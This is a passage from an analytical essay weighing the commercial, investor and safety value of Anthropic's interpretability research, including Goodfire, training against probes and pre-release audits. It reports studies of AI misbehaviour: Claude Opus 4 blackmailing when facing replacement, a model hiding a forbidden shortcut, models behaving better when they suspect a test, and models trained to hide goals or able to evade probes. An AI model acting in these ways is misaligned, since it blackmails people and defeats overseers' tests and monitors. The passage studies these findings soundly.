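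Customers would notice if the probe also made fewer mistakes. A safeguard that mistakes a student's biology question for an attempt to make a weapon interrupts legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was promising 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions in its new models, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. At the same time, OpenAI was warning that the safeguards on its own new model might slow or stop legitimate tasks. Reductions like those Anthropic promised appeal to buyers whatever method produces them. If a probe could distinguish the student from the weapon-maker better than a text-only filter, interpretability would help sell Claude even to buyers who had never heard of the research.

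In 2026 Anthropic planned to make Claude Fable 5 worse at helping people develop rival frontier models, without telling those users. Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, quotes the plan in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. The possible methods were rewriting the prompt, light fine-tuning and steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction that developers add to a model's activity, much as Anthropic had done with the bridge. The company expected the measures to affect about 3 in every 10,000 requests, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The plan was controversial, and Anthropic replaced it. Under the new plan, Claude Opus 4.8 answers such requests and the user is told about the switch.

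Steering suited this plan partly because it leaves no trace in the user's prompt, which had also helped make it a good demonstration. But people had chosen to talk to Golden Gate Claude by clicking on a logo, whereas Fable's customers would have been paying for a model without knowing that Anthropic had weakened it for certain tasks. Thompson thought the episode confirmed critics' fears about relying on Anthropic as a supplier, because the company had shown itself able and willing to alter its models silently. The episode is only modest evidence that interpretability research has reached the product, since steering was one of three listed methods and a developer can find a steering vector without an SAE. It does show that greater control over a model's internals can make customers trust its developer less.

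### Safety, reputation and the research itself

People who regard interpretability as a commercial asset often conflate three claims, each of which could be true without the next: that safety sells, that interpretability supports Anthropic's reputation for safety, and that interpretability itself sells.

Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to the claim that safety attracts customers. In it, Anthropic tells investors that businesses may choose the company partly because it presents itself as focused on safety, and that losing this reputation could hurt sales. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how many customers care about safety. But Anthropic evidently thought the reputation valuable enough to warn investors about losing it.

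Thompson makes a larger claim for safety, mainly about Anthropic's business strategy rather than what customers want. He notes that AI developers lose money if their models become interchangeable. They therefore need to deal with users directly, instead of supplying other software companies, and they need data from real use to improve their models. He argues that Anthropic pursues both aims in the name of safety. When it released Fable, for example, it began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, even though it had promised some businesses that it would keep none. Anthropic said it needed the data to prevent jailbreaks and would not train on it, but Thompson suspects it eventually will.

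He thinks the company is sincere, and that its justifications work because its leaders believe they alone take the dangers seriously enough. That belief attracts researchers, keeps the staff united and lets the company adopt profitable policies with a clear conscience. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for its users and is often right. In his view, safety is a "superpower" because it gives Anthropic better staff and more freedom to act, which give it better products to sell.

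The argument explains much of Anthropic's confidence, but the data policy is an awkward example. If Mowshowitz is right about the third quarter, keeping customers' data lost the company sales. Customers can value a supplier's reputation for safety and still dislike its safeguards. Anthropic seems to have understood this, since it promised fewer interventions shortly before it applied to sell shares.

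Anthropic would have a reputation for safety without its interpretability research, although the research may add to it. In his essay on the business value of Anthropic's concern for safety, Thompson refers to the founders' departure from OpenAI, the cautious release of powerful models and the company's disputes with the US government, but he doesn't discuss interpretability research. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic likewise links its commitment to safety to its legal form as a public benefit corporation, and describes a trust that will be able to choose most of its directors. It kept this wording in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which gave the expected price of its shares.

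The research may offer something that governance can't, a working demonstration that people can try for themselves. A trust or a legal form is a promise about how a company will behave. Someone who had talked to Golden Gate Claude knew that Anthropic could find a concept inside its model and change it. They might have assumed that the company could do the same with deception, but the demonstration didn't show this, and the October evaluation gave them reason to doubt it. Anthropic's reputation is stronger than the evidence justifies to the extent that it depends on that assumption.

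The claim that interpretability itself wins customers has the least support. The investment firm Inter Capital comes close to making it, saying that Anthropic has become the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare, where buyers check a supplier's governance and the explainability of its models. It gives part of the credit to the company's steady publication of safety research. This is the firm's opinion, not a customer's testimony, and it credits the research jointly with the trust and the legal form. It is also in tension with the Department of War's complaint in 2026 that relying on Claude would mean operating a black box.

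Even a buyer who insists on explainability may not be asking for what Anthropic publishes. A bank has to explain its decision to a rejected applicant, and a paper on how Claude works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas doesn't help with that. The buyer may accept a written record of the model's stated reasons, or have a person make the decision and use Claude only to gather documents, and neither arrangement requires anyone to examine the model's internal workings.

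A few contracts could provide much better evidence than many headlines. Salespeople often record why a customer chose them, so Anthropic may already know how often buyers mention interpretability and whether they would have signed without it. The most convincing case would be a lender that tested Claude against an equally capable rival at the same price and chose Claude because Anthropic could show which internal features had affected a decision. For now, most of the people who say that interpretability appeals to buyers stand to gain from it, including Amodei.

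## Does interpretability attract investors? The funding rounds and Goodfire

Anthropic's earliest investors had no product to try, and the company earned no revenue until 2023. They had to judge it by its people and its research plans, and interpretability was prominent in both.

### Anthropic's announcements from 2021 to 2026

When it raised $124 million in May 2021, Anthropic (2021) said it would use the money to develop large AI systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust". It listed seven subjects its team had already researched, two of which, circuit-based interpretability and multimodal neurons, were Olah's. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also took part. Tallinn and Moskovitz were already funding efforts to reduce the risks of AI, so research that promised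 to make models safer could appeal to them even if it never made a profit.

In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's $580 million funding round. In its announcement, Anthropic reported progress in "mathematically reverse engineering the behavior of small language models". It also planned to build tools for looking inside larger models, so that it could be confident their safeguards worked. Anthropic wrote more about its interpretability research in this announcement than in any later funding announcement.

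| Announced | Raised | Valuation | Interpretability in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Not given | Part of the round's purpose |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Not given | Progress so far and plans |
| May 2023 | $450 million | Not given | None |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | One of several uses for the money |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | A cause of the company's growth |
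| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | None |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Named first among the uses for the money |

The table leaves out money that came in other ways, such as the investments of up to $8 billion that Amazon announced in 2023 and 2024, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*.

By May 2023 Anthropic had launched Claude and was writing mainly about products, business customers and techniques for making models behave well. Superposition was still hindering interpretability research, so there was also less progress to report. Anthropic (2025) returned to the subject in March 2025, saying it would "deepen its research in mechanistic interpretability and alignment", as well as develop new models, buy more computing power and expand abroad.

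Six months later Anthropic went much further, attributing its growth partly to frontier research, including interpretability, and saying that this work helped to "underpin the performance and reliability of our models". In his April essay, Amodei had still been looking for commercial uses of interpretability. If the research was already improving Claude's performance by September, investors had a good reason to fund it, but Anthropic gave no example of such an improvement.

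Anthropic (2026) then raised $30 billion in February, in an announcement that gave many figures on revenue, coding and business customers but didn't mention interpretability. In May, Anthropic (2026) put "safety and interpretability research" ahead of computing power when it listed what $65 billion would pay for. That order is weak evidence of the company's priorities, since it didn't say how much each use would receive. Its contracts are better evidence, because by the time of the share sale it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and the infrastructure to run it.

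### What investors were paying for by 2026

Anthropic's valuation has risen with its revenue. Its "run-rate" revenue, roughly what it would earn in a year at its current pace of sales, was just over $5 billion in August 2025, $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion in May. Investors valued the company at about 37 times its run-rate revenue in September, 27 times in February and 21 times in May. They paid less per dollar of revenue in May, when Anthropic put interpretability first, than in February, when it left interpretability out. Investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company grows, so this comparison can't rule out a small effect from interpretability, but revenue growth alone can account for the rise in valuation.

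The investors Anthropic quoted in these announcements talked mostly about growth. In September 2025 a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ expressed belief in the leaders' values and their ability to shape responsible AI, and in February an executive at GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, praised the company's standard of safety. None of the four investors quoted in May mentioned safety, and nobody in the three announcements mentioned interpretability. Since Anthropic chose which remarks to publish and likes to talk about its research, it would probably have included praise for interpretability if an important investor had offered it.

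The public share sale in November 2026 raised more than any of the private rounds. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78, and that its founders sold another 23 million. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy a further $26 billion of shares privately. The total was a record of more than $107 billion, of which about $1.9 billion went to the founders. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the company at $83 a share at about $1.1 trillion, counting only shares already issued, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue. On the first day of trading, 19 November, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the sale price.

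Many of those buyers had reasons unrelated to research. Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, and the other private buyers make chips, so they all profit when it expands. According to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), the analytics firm Intropic expects index funds, which buy whatever is in the index they track, to buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. An analyst in the same article thought some other buyers didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

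There is still a reasonable argument that investors should value interpretability. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft of the prospectus in which the company warned that its models might recognise when they are being tested, which limits how well it can assess their safety. Shareholders who take this seriously should want researchers to study the models' internals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $1.5 trillion company has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would halve its value. Research that reduced the chance to 1.5% would save shareholders an expected $3.75 billion a year, far more than an interpretability team is likely to cost.

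Anthropic didn't make this calculation for investors. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear, though it also said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI. An investor could accept the insurance argument and still not know whether interpretability reduces the chance of an accident by a quarter or hardly at all.

Interpretability probably mattered most to investors when Anthropic was small and had no sales. Even then, the team's earlier work on GPT-3 and on how models improve with size gave investors a more ordinary reason to expect a valuable company. By 2026 Anthropic didn't need the research to raise money. Mowshowitz quotes the prospectus as saying that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. If interpretability does attract further investment,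 most of the money will presumably go on computing power, which again raises the question of whether the research speeds up AI.

### A company built on interpretability

Anthropic's investors are buying a business with billions of dollars in sales as well as an interpretability team. The valuation of Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, is better evidence of how much investors value interpretability, because that is nearly all the company has to sell.

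Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, former colleagues at the recruiting company RippleMatch, founded Goodfire with Tom McGrath, who had started an interpretability team at DeepMind. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the company's first funding in August 2024, in a round led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed, with Menlo Ventures among the other investors. Goodfire promised developers a way to see why a model misbehaved and to correct it from the inside, with less retraining and less trial and error over prompts. Two months later, Anthropic published its own tests of steering, in which written instructions worked about as well, so Goodfire had to find uses for interpretability that prompting couldn't match.

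Anthropic has been linked to Goodfire since the company's first funding round. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) explains that Menlo's money in that round came from its Anthology Fund, which it runs with Anthropic to back young AI companies. Goodfire became the first company from the fund to raise a Series A, the larger round that usually follows seed funding. Menlo led the $50 million round in April 2025, and Anthropic invested directly, reportedly $1 million. According to Menlo, this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company.

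By then Goodfire had hired Lee Sharkey, a pioneer of SAEs for language models, and Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's interpretability team with Olah. Cammarata had praised the company in its first funding announcement, before he joined.

In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. B Capital led the round. Goodfire named several other investors and added "and others". Anthropic was not among those named.

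Investors will evidently pay for interpretability by itself, which is the best evidence so far that the research has commercial value. But a week after Goodfire's announcement, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, about 300 times Goodfire's valuation. Anthropic's interpretability team might be worth more than Goodfire because it can study Claude from the inside, which Goodfire can't. Even if the team were worth ten times as much as Goodfire, it would account for only about 3% of Anthropic's valuation.

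The two companies also share several investors. Lightspeed led Anthropic's March 2025 round, in which Menlo also invested. Salesforce's investment arm and Eric Schmidt have put money into both companies. These investors may have learned from Anthropic why interpretability matters and then looked for another way to invest in it. If so, Anthropic's research helped Goodfire raise money. The overlap also makes Goodfire's valuation a less independent measure of what investors in general think, since some of Goodfire's backers already had a stake in the success of Anthropic's ideas.

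### What a million dollars can show

Anthropic's $1 million contribution to Goodfire's Series A was 2% of the round and about 0.03% of the $3.5 billion Anthropic had raised the month before.

Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* quotes Amodei's reason for the investment, which was that understanding had to keep pace with AI's growing abilities and that mechanistic interpretability was "among the best bets" for turning black boxes into systems that people could understand and steer. This is consistent with the essay he published that month, in which he urged other companies to take up the work. Goodfire's tools were meant for any developer's models, so the money could help make the models of Anthropic's competitors easier to understand, and Anthropic would have had little reason to fund that if it wanted to keep interpretability to itself.

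Anthropic's investment in Goodfire is weak evidence of sincerity because it was so small. An insincere company could have spent the same amount to get two flattering announcements, each quoting its chief executive. The investment is better evidence of Goodfire's quality, since Anthropic employs some of the few people able to judge an interpretability company. Other investors could reasonably treat its participation as an expert's opinion, which may have been worth more to Goodfire than the money.

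A $1 million investment would not normally buy much control either. If the round valued Goodfire at $250 million, a figure invented for illustration, Anthropic would own 0.4% of the company. Deedy Das, the Menlo partner behind the investment, took a seat on Goodfire's board, and neither Goodfire nor Menlo mentioned one for Anthropic. Through Menlo and the Anthology Fund, Anthropic might hear early about Goodfire's methods or get to know people it would like to hire. Those relationships could be worth more than the shares, but Anthropic would have them without investing the $1 million.

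Goodfire's staff have so far been willing to contradict Anthropic, which owns part of the company. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata attacked the evidence for superposition, the theory on which Anthropic had built years of work, and McGrath has disagreed openly with Amodei about how to use interpretability. A critic might still worry about subtler influence, since interpretability is a small field and a young company might hesitate to contradict researchers at one of its owners.

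### From Ember to Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's original product was Ember, a platform that lets customers find features in a model and raise or lower them. By 2026 the company was offering a broader "model design environment", which it and its customers use to examine a model and its training data, change the model's behaviour and monitor it in use. Goodfire works closely with a few partners, including Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. The introduction to *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with McGrath and Balsam, mentions a first wave of well-known customers, a couple of which had discovered Goodfire through the podcast in 2024. So publicity about interpretability can win customers, at least for a company that sells it.

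Much of Goodfire's work is on scientific models rather than chatbots. The company tries to extract what models trained on DNA and other biological data have learned, in a form people can use. McGrath had co-written a paper on extracting concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and teaching some of them to a grandmaster. Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute said Goodfire's tools had extracted new biological concepts from Evo 2, a model of DNA.

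Goodfire's most striking scientific claim is that it has found a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs, for Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente had built a model from epigenetic data, which record chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering the DNA sequence. Goodfire identified the signals this model used to detect the disease. It called the result the first major finding in natural science to come from reverse-engineering a model of this kind. The funding announcement does not include the number of patients, the accuracy of the markers or any outside confirmation. Prima Mente supplied the model, so its agreement wouldn't be an independent check.

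Outsiders could check the claim without knowing anything about interpretability. They would test samples from new patients, preferably at different hospitals, to see whether the markers separated people with Alzheimer's from those without. A marker that reflected how one laboratory stored its samples would fail. This is a much fairer test than asking whether a feature's label seems to fit, because the markers are checked against who has the disease. A success would show that interpretability can produce useful science, though it wouldn't make a frontier model any safer.

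In its other headline result, Goodfire says it halved hallucinations, the false statements that language models invent, in one model. The researchers trained a probe to recognise hallucinations from the model's internal activity. They then used the probe to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. Goodfire reports that the method kept working in training runs of up to billions of tokens.

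Goodfire's announcement doesn't give the number of hallucinations before and after, or cite anyone outside the company who has repeated the experiment. A fall from 20 false claims in 100 answers to 10 would matter much more to a customer than a fall from 2 to 1. The customer would also need to know how many true claims the model stopped making, because a model can avoid errors by saying less. Until outsiders measure both, the claim that hallucinations fell by half rests on the company's own account, published while it was raising money.

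### Using the tools in training

The hallucination experiment goes against Amodei's advice to be very hesitant about training important models on the results of interpretability tools. The three-number example from earlier shows how a model could learn to evade a probe. Suppose inventing a fact raises the first number in the model's activity from 2 to 9, and a probe raises an alarm above 5. If training penalizes the model for triggering the alarm, the model may stop inventing facts. Or it may keep inventing them but raise the second number instead, so the probe no longer detects them.

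Goodfire wants to make this kind of training routine. On the day it announced the $150 million, it published McGrath's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He complains that developers now work by guessing, training a model, testing it, adjusting the training and trying again. He would rather examine what each piece of training data is about to teach the model and decide which parts the model should learn.

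His example is a set of arithmetic problems solved in pirate speech. A model trained on them gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate these effects, the researchers calculate, for every token, the direction in which training pushes the model's activity. They multiply each SAE feature's strength by the overlap between its direction and this push, and average the result over the text. If the push on one token is (0.1, 0.2, 0), a "pirate" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 10 scores 10 × (0.06 + 0.16) = 2.2. An "arithmetic" feature with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and strength 5 scores 5 × 0.12 = 0.6. In this invented case, training on the text mostly makes the model talk like a pirate.

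McGrath says the obvious remedy, removing the pirate direction from each update, fails because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns to represent it another way. He says other algorithms can remove the unwanted lesson without pushing against what training rewards. He calls this principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the calculation that assigns each weight its share of the error. Goodfire's present techniques work on fairly simple behaviour, and he presents control over complex behaviour as a distant aim.

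Critics fear that Goodfire is giving up the clumsy cycle of guessing and checking. One has argued that this cycle is among the best assurances people have that training isn't shaping a model's internals to look good.

McGrath accepts that the simplest version of training against a probe has this problem. In the hallucination experiment, Goodfire therefore ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whose weights never changed. The model in training wrote an answer, the frozen copy processed it, and the probe examined the copy's activity. This meant the model in training could no longer earn a reward by rearranging its own internals. It could still have learned to write false statements that did not register as false in the frozen copy. But Goodfire found, to its surprise, that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself. This is evidence against the view that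 any training on a probe must ruin it, though it covers only one behaviour and comes from a company with a strong interest in the answer.

Amodei's larger worry was that developers would lose interpretability as an independent test. McGrath suggests using one set of tools for training and keeping another for the final test. Tools used throughout training have to use little compute, so SAEs would suit that stage. Developers run the final test only once, before release, so they can use slower methods. McGrath is most hopeful about AI agents that investigate a model at length and models trained to answer questions about another model's activity.

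The plan depends on whether the training tools and the test tools miss different faults. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and the training tools find 90, which training then removes. If the test tools find 90% of faults and their blind spots are unrelated to those of the training tools, they will catch about nine of the remaining ten. If the blind spots are the same, they may catch none, and the developer will release a model that passed its tests but still has ten faults. McGrath acknowledges this limit. The most successful tools so far share assumptions about how models represent concepts, and he calls all the proposed solutions, including his own, hypothetical.

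Cammarata's later work could help here. Mowshowitz quotes his preliminary estimate that in Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model than GPT-2 XL, about 90% of the neuron signals he examined have one main function. A test that reads neurons directly wouldn't rely on SAEs, so it might detect what they miss, though it would still miss some things. In the Hindustan Times, Nanda imagines a neuron that recognises pointed objects but also forms part of a plan to take over the world whenever a representation of socks is active. An examiner who had correctly labelled both the neuron and the representation would see pointed objects and socks but miss the plan.

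Goodfire has a commercial reason to train models this way, because customers will pay for fewer hallucinations. McGrath also values training because it gives researchers a measurable result to improve. Anthropic's small stake gives it little influence over Goodfire's direction, and it invested ten months before McGrath's essay appeared.

Hallucinations are also easy to check. If a model claims that a bridge opened in 1935, a researcher can look up the date to see whether the probe was right. That is how Goodfire knew its probe still worked after training. Nobody has a comparable list of correct answers for whether a model is hiding its intentions. If training taught a model to defeat a probe for deception, the developer would see the probe stop flagging deception, just as if the training had made the model honest.

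## Has interpretability made released models safer?

In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged other researchers to identify it. Because they had chosen the goal themselves, they could check the others' answers. Amodei cited the exercise as a way to help close the "gap from abstract theory to practical value" in interpretability.

The charge that the research is for show is much weaker if the research has made Claude safer. To do that, looking inside a model has to reveal something that testing its behavior missed, and Anthropic has to change the model or hold it back as a result. Anthropic mostly reports on its own audits, so whether anyone independent has checked them also matters.

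### Four teams and a planted goal

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers imperfectly. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers wrote documents describing 52 flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong. They trained a language model on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting most of the flaws. It began to exploit the rest too, so it had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

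Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training data and could use SAEs, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read its replies. Only the three teams with fuller access found the hidden aim.

This result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks, for two reasons. The training documents described the model's flaws in plain English, so a team could find them by searching the data without examining the model's internal activity. Also, only one team was restricted to prompts, and it could easily have failed by chance even if such teams succeed half the time.

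In a follow-up study, the researchers found SAE features related to the flaws by examining the model's activity just before it began replying. Using text alone, they also got the model to reveal what it had learned to hide in its own replies, by having it write the user's side of the conversation.

Later experiments compared the tools more directly. In *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with planted faults, an AI agent searching for the faults did best with tools for questioning a model from outside, although tools for examining its internals sometimes helped. Anthropic got a better result for internal access with natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in English. An automated auditor without the training data found the planted aim 12% to 15% of the time with these descriptions, and less than 3% of the time with only other tools. Interpretability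 met Casper's standard of usefulness here because it beat the alternatives at a task somebody needs done, although the auditor still failed about six times in seven.

Nobody was going to release the model with the planted aim, so the experiment couldn't affect a release. Researchers later made a similar model from an open-weight model, so outsiders can at least repeat this kind of test.

### What Anthropic found before release

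Anthropic has reported white-box audits in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to Claude Opus 5.5 a year later. Much of this work concerns whether a model recognises that someone is testing it.

The problem was already visible in models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested models in simulated companies that were about to replace them. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. The comparison doesn't prove that suspecting a test caused the better behaviour, since something else about a run might have affected both.

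Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations in Anthropic's automated audit. Because researchers had access to the model's internals, they could test whether recognising tests improved its behaviour. They compared its internal activity on prompts that looked like tests with its activity on realistic ones, and treated the difference as a direction for test awareness. When they suppressed that direction, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, though by Anthropic's account still no more than earlier Claude models had. Part of its good record therefore depended on recognising the tests, which nobody could have established by reading its answers.

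In *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, the blogger savvyoverthinking treats findings of this kind as support for Yudkowsky and Soares, and compares good behaviour during a test to sucralose. Humans evolved a taste for sweetness because it led them to energy, then invented a sweetener without calories. Likewise, training that rewards a model for passing tests may produce a model that is merely good at passing tests. The finding fits both this theory and a milder one, in which a mostly well-behaved model is a little more careful when it thinks someone is watching. The modest size of the effect in Sonnet 4.5 favours the milder theory for that model.

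Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 anyway. Two months later, it reported that for Opus 4.5 it had dropped some training material that it suspected of teaching models to recognise tests. Interpretability deserves only part of the credit for this change, because Sonnet 4.5's own remarks had already revealed the problem.

Using access to the models' internals, natural language autoencoders later detected unstated suspicions that outside testing had missed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, their descriptions suggested that Claude took the problem for a test 26% of the time, although it never said so. In ordinary conversations with users, the figure was below 1%. The descriptions can be wrong, but if the mentions of tests were simply made up, they would probably appear in ordinary conversations too.

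In other cases, researchers looked inside the model to explain odd behaviour that someone had already noticed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the autoencoders' descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview took a forbidden shortcut and hid what it had done, and features associated with concealment were active as it did so. These explanations are useful because a developer who knows that a model hid something on purpose will respond differently from one who thinks it made a mistake. But the language fault posed little danger, and the cover-up was visible in the model's behaviour.

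None of these findings is known to have stopped a release. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but it cited the model's skill at hacking, which it had measured by testing the model's behavior rather than by examining its internals.

The July 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, on the patterns that make Claude likely to say a word later, may prove more useful for audits. An examiner could look for words such as "test" or "hide" that are present inside the model but absent from its answer. A partial replication on a public model gives this method the best independent support of any of these, though it supports the science rather than any particular audit of Claude. The method looks only for representations that the model can put into words, so it could miss a harmful process that never takes a form close to language.

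### How much weight the audits carry

Interpretability is one of several kinds of evidence in Anthropic's formal safety arguments. One claim in an Anthropic risk report from early 2026 was that the model could not have undermined the company's assessment of it. "Exploratory interpretability" came sixth among the kinds of evidence for this, after others including the model's unreliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to sabotage work, and exercises with deliberately faulty models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview covered how well the model could keep secrets and reason without writing its reasoning down. A model with those abilities reveals less in its text, which makes access to its internals more valuable.

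Outsiders have checked some of these arguments as a whole. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic published the report with a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A year later METR questioned the methods of a newer risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A reviewer can agree that the risk is low because the models aren't yet capable of a successful plot, without judging whether the interpretability evidence is sound.

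The companies also largely set the rules for these checks themselves. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the American government's centre for testing AI models, complained that AI companies were drawing up their own auditing standards instead of asking for more oversight from the centre.

### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

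In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported discouraging results for SAEs. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks unlike those in the training examples. An ordinary probe, without an SAE, did this almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

The team then built detectors from SAE features. A detector that used only the best feature couldn't even fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

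Another test suggested that this happened because the SAE had discarded information the probe needed. The team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity instead of the activity itself, and this probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. The part of the activity that an SAE leaves out, up to about a third in Claude 3 Sonnet, can matter a great deal if it contains the signal for harmful intent.

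The DeepMind team decided to give SAEs a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which tested SAEs on 113 classification tasks. SAEs outperformed standard methods on some tasks, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. The two studies share some authors, so they are not fully independent.

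These results count against SAEs, the method on which Anthropic had spent much of its effort, at least for detecting something a developer can already name. Probes also use the model's internal activity, so the results don't count against looking inside models. A probe is the better choice for an engineer who wants to catch harmful requests, but SAEs may still help one who doesn't yet know what to look for, as they seem to have helped some of the teams searching for the planted goal.

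Probes have also come closer than anything else in the field to protecting people directly. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic described a safeguard that combines probes with separate AI models that check conversations for dangerous requests. The first stage uses little computing power to screen every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stage that uses more. The company reported that the system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of its earlier version and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Google DeepMind, a competitor with its own reputation to protect, has also reported using probes against misuse of its Gemini models, which is some confirmation that they are useful.

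An engineer can use a probe of this kind to make a released model safer without knowing how the model represents danger. Anthropic's publicity has mostly been about the more ambitious project of explaining how models work, but the results that fit most easily into a product came from a method that researchers were using before Anthropic existed.

### Whether any method can catch a deceptive model

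Dan Hendrycks, who also co-wrote the *Safetywashing* paper by Ren and colleagues, thinks the more ambitious project is a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that a decade of work has produced little of practical use. They list methods that seemed promising and then disappointed, ending with SAEs. In one example, DeepMind researchers spent months working out how a model with 70 billion weights answers multiple-choice questions, and their explanation held up poorly when the task changed slightly.

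Hendrycks and Hiscott think the reason is complexity. A large model may take up a terabyte, and an explanation a person can absorb has to be millions of times smaller. If the model's behaviour depends on many small interactions, any explanation that short will leave out some that matter. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following each molecule, and psychologists explain decisions without tracing each neuron.

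They recommend starting with patterns across the whole network that go with some property, such as honesty, and then learning to detect and change them. Hendrycks helped to develop this approach, called representation engineering, so he has a stake in its success. Like probes and steering, it examines and alters a model's internal activity. The dispute is therefore about whether to analyse the network piece by piece, and Anthropic has moved some way towards its critics' position. Anthropic derived its test-awareness direction in Sonnet 4.5 by comparing whole patterns of activity, much as they advise.

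Their argument from complexity is strongest against a complete explanation of a model, which an auditor rarely needs. A doctor can find a broken leg without a theory of the whole body, and an auditor who can't explain how a model writes poetry may still find that it classifies a prompt as a likely test. But a partial explanation can't show that a model has no hidden faults, because the part left out might contain one.

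Neel Nanda, who leads the team that reported the disappointing results with SAEs, argued against the importance of his own speciality in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). His main point was that researchers can sometimes show that a model is deceptive, but failing to find deception proves little as long as their tools leave part of the model unexplained. They also can't test the tools on a real example of a model plotting against its developers, because they have none, and tools that find planted faults may not find real deception. A more capable model might learn to think in ways that the tools can't read.

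Nanda wanted developers to use several imperfect layers of defence, including interpretability, rather than rely on testing models from the outside, which he thought could not give high confidence either. For example, if monitors that read the model's text catch 80% of cases of some fault and a probe catches half of the rest, together they catch 90%. He thought interpretability could also help to explain strange behaviour, as Anthropic has since used it to do, and to make tests harder for the model to recognise as tests.

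His position has become common among people who favour more funding for the research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* urges the US government to fund interpretability research and to prefer interpretable AI when buying AI systems. The memo cites Hendrycks and Hiscott as sceptics and accepts that a good safety strategy also needs many other parts, including behavioural tests and limits on what a model can do.

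If Nanda is right, interpretability could still make models safer, but a scan that finds no problems should reassure people only a little, and a company that treated one as permission to release a model would be misusing the research.

### The break-ins of 2026

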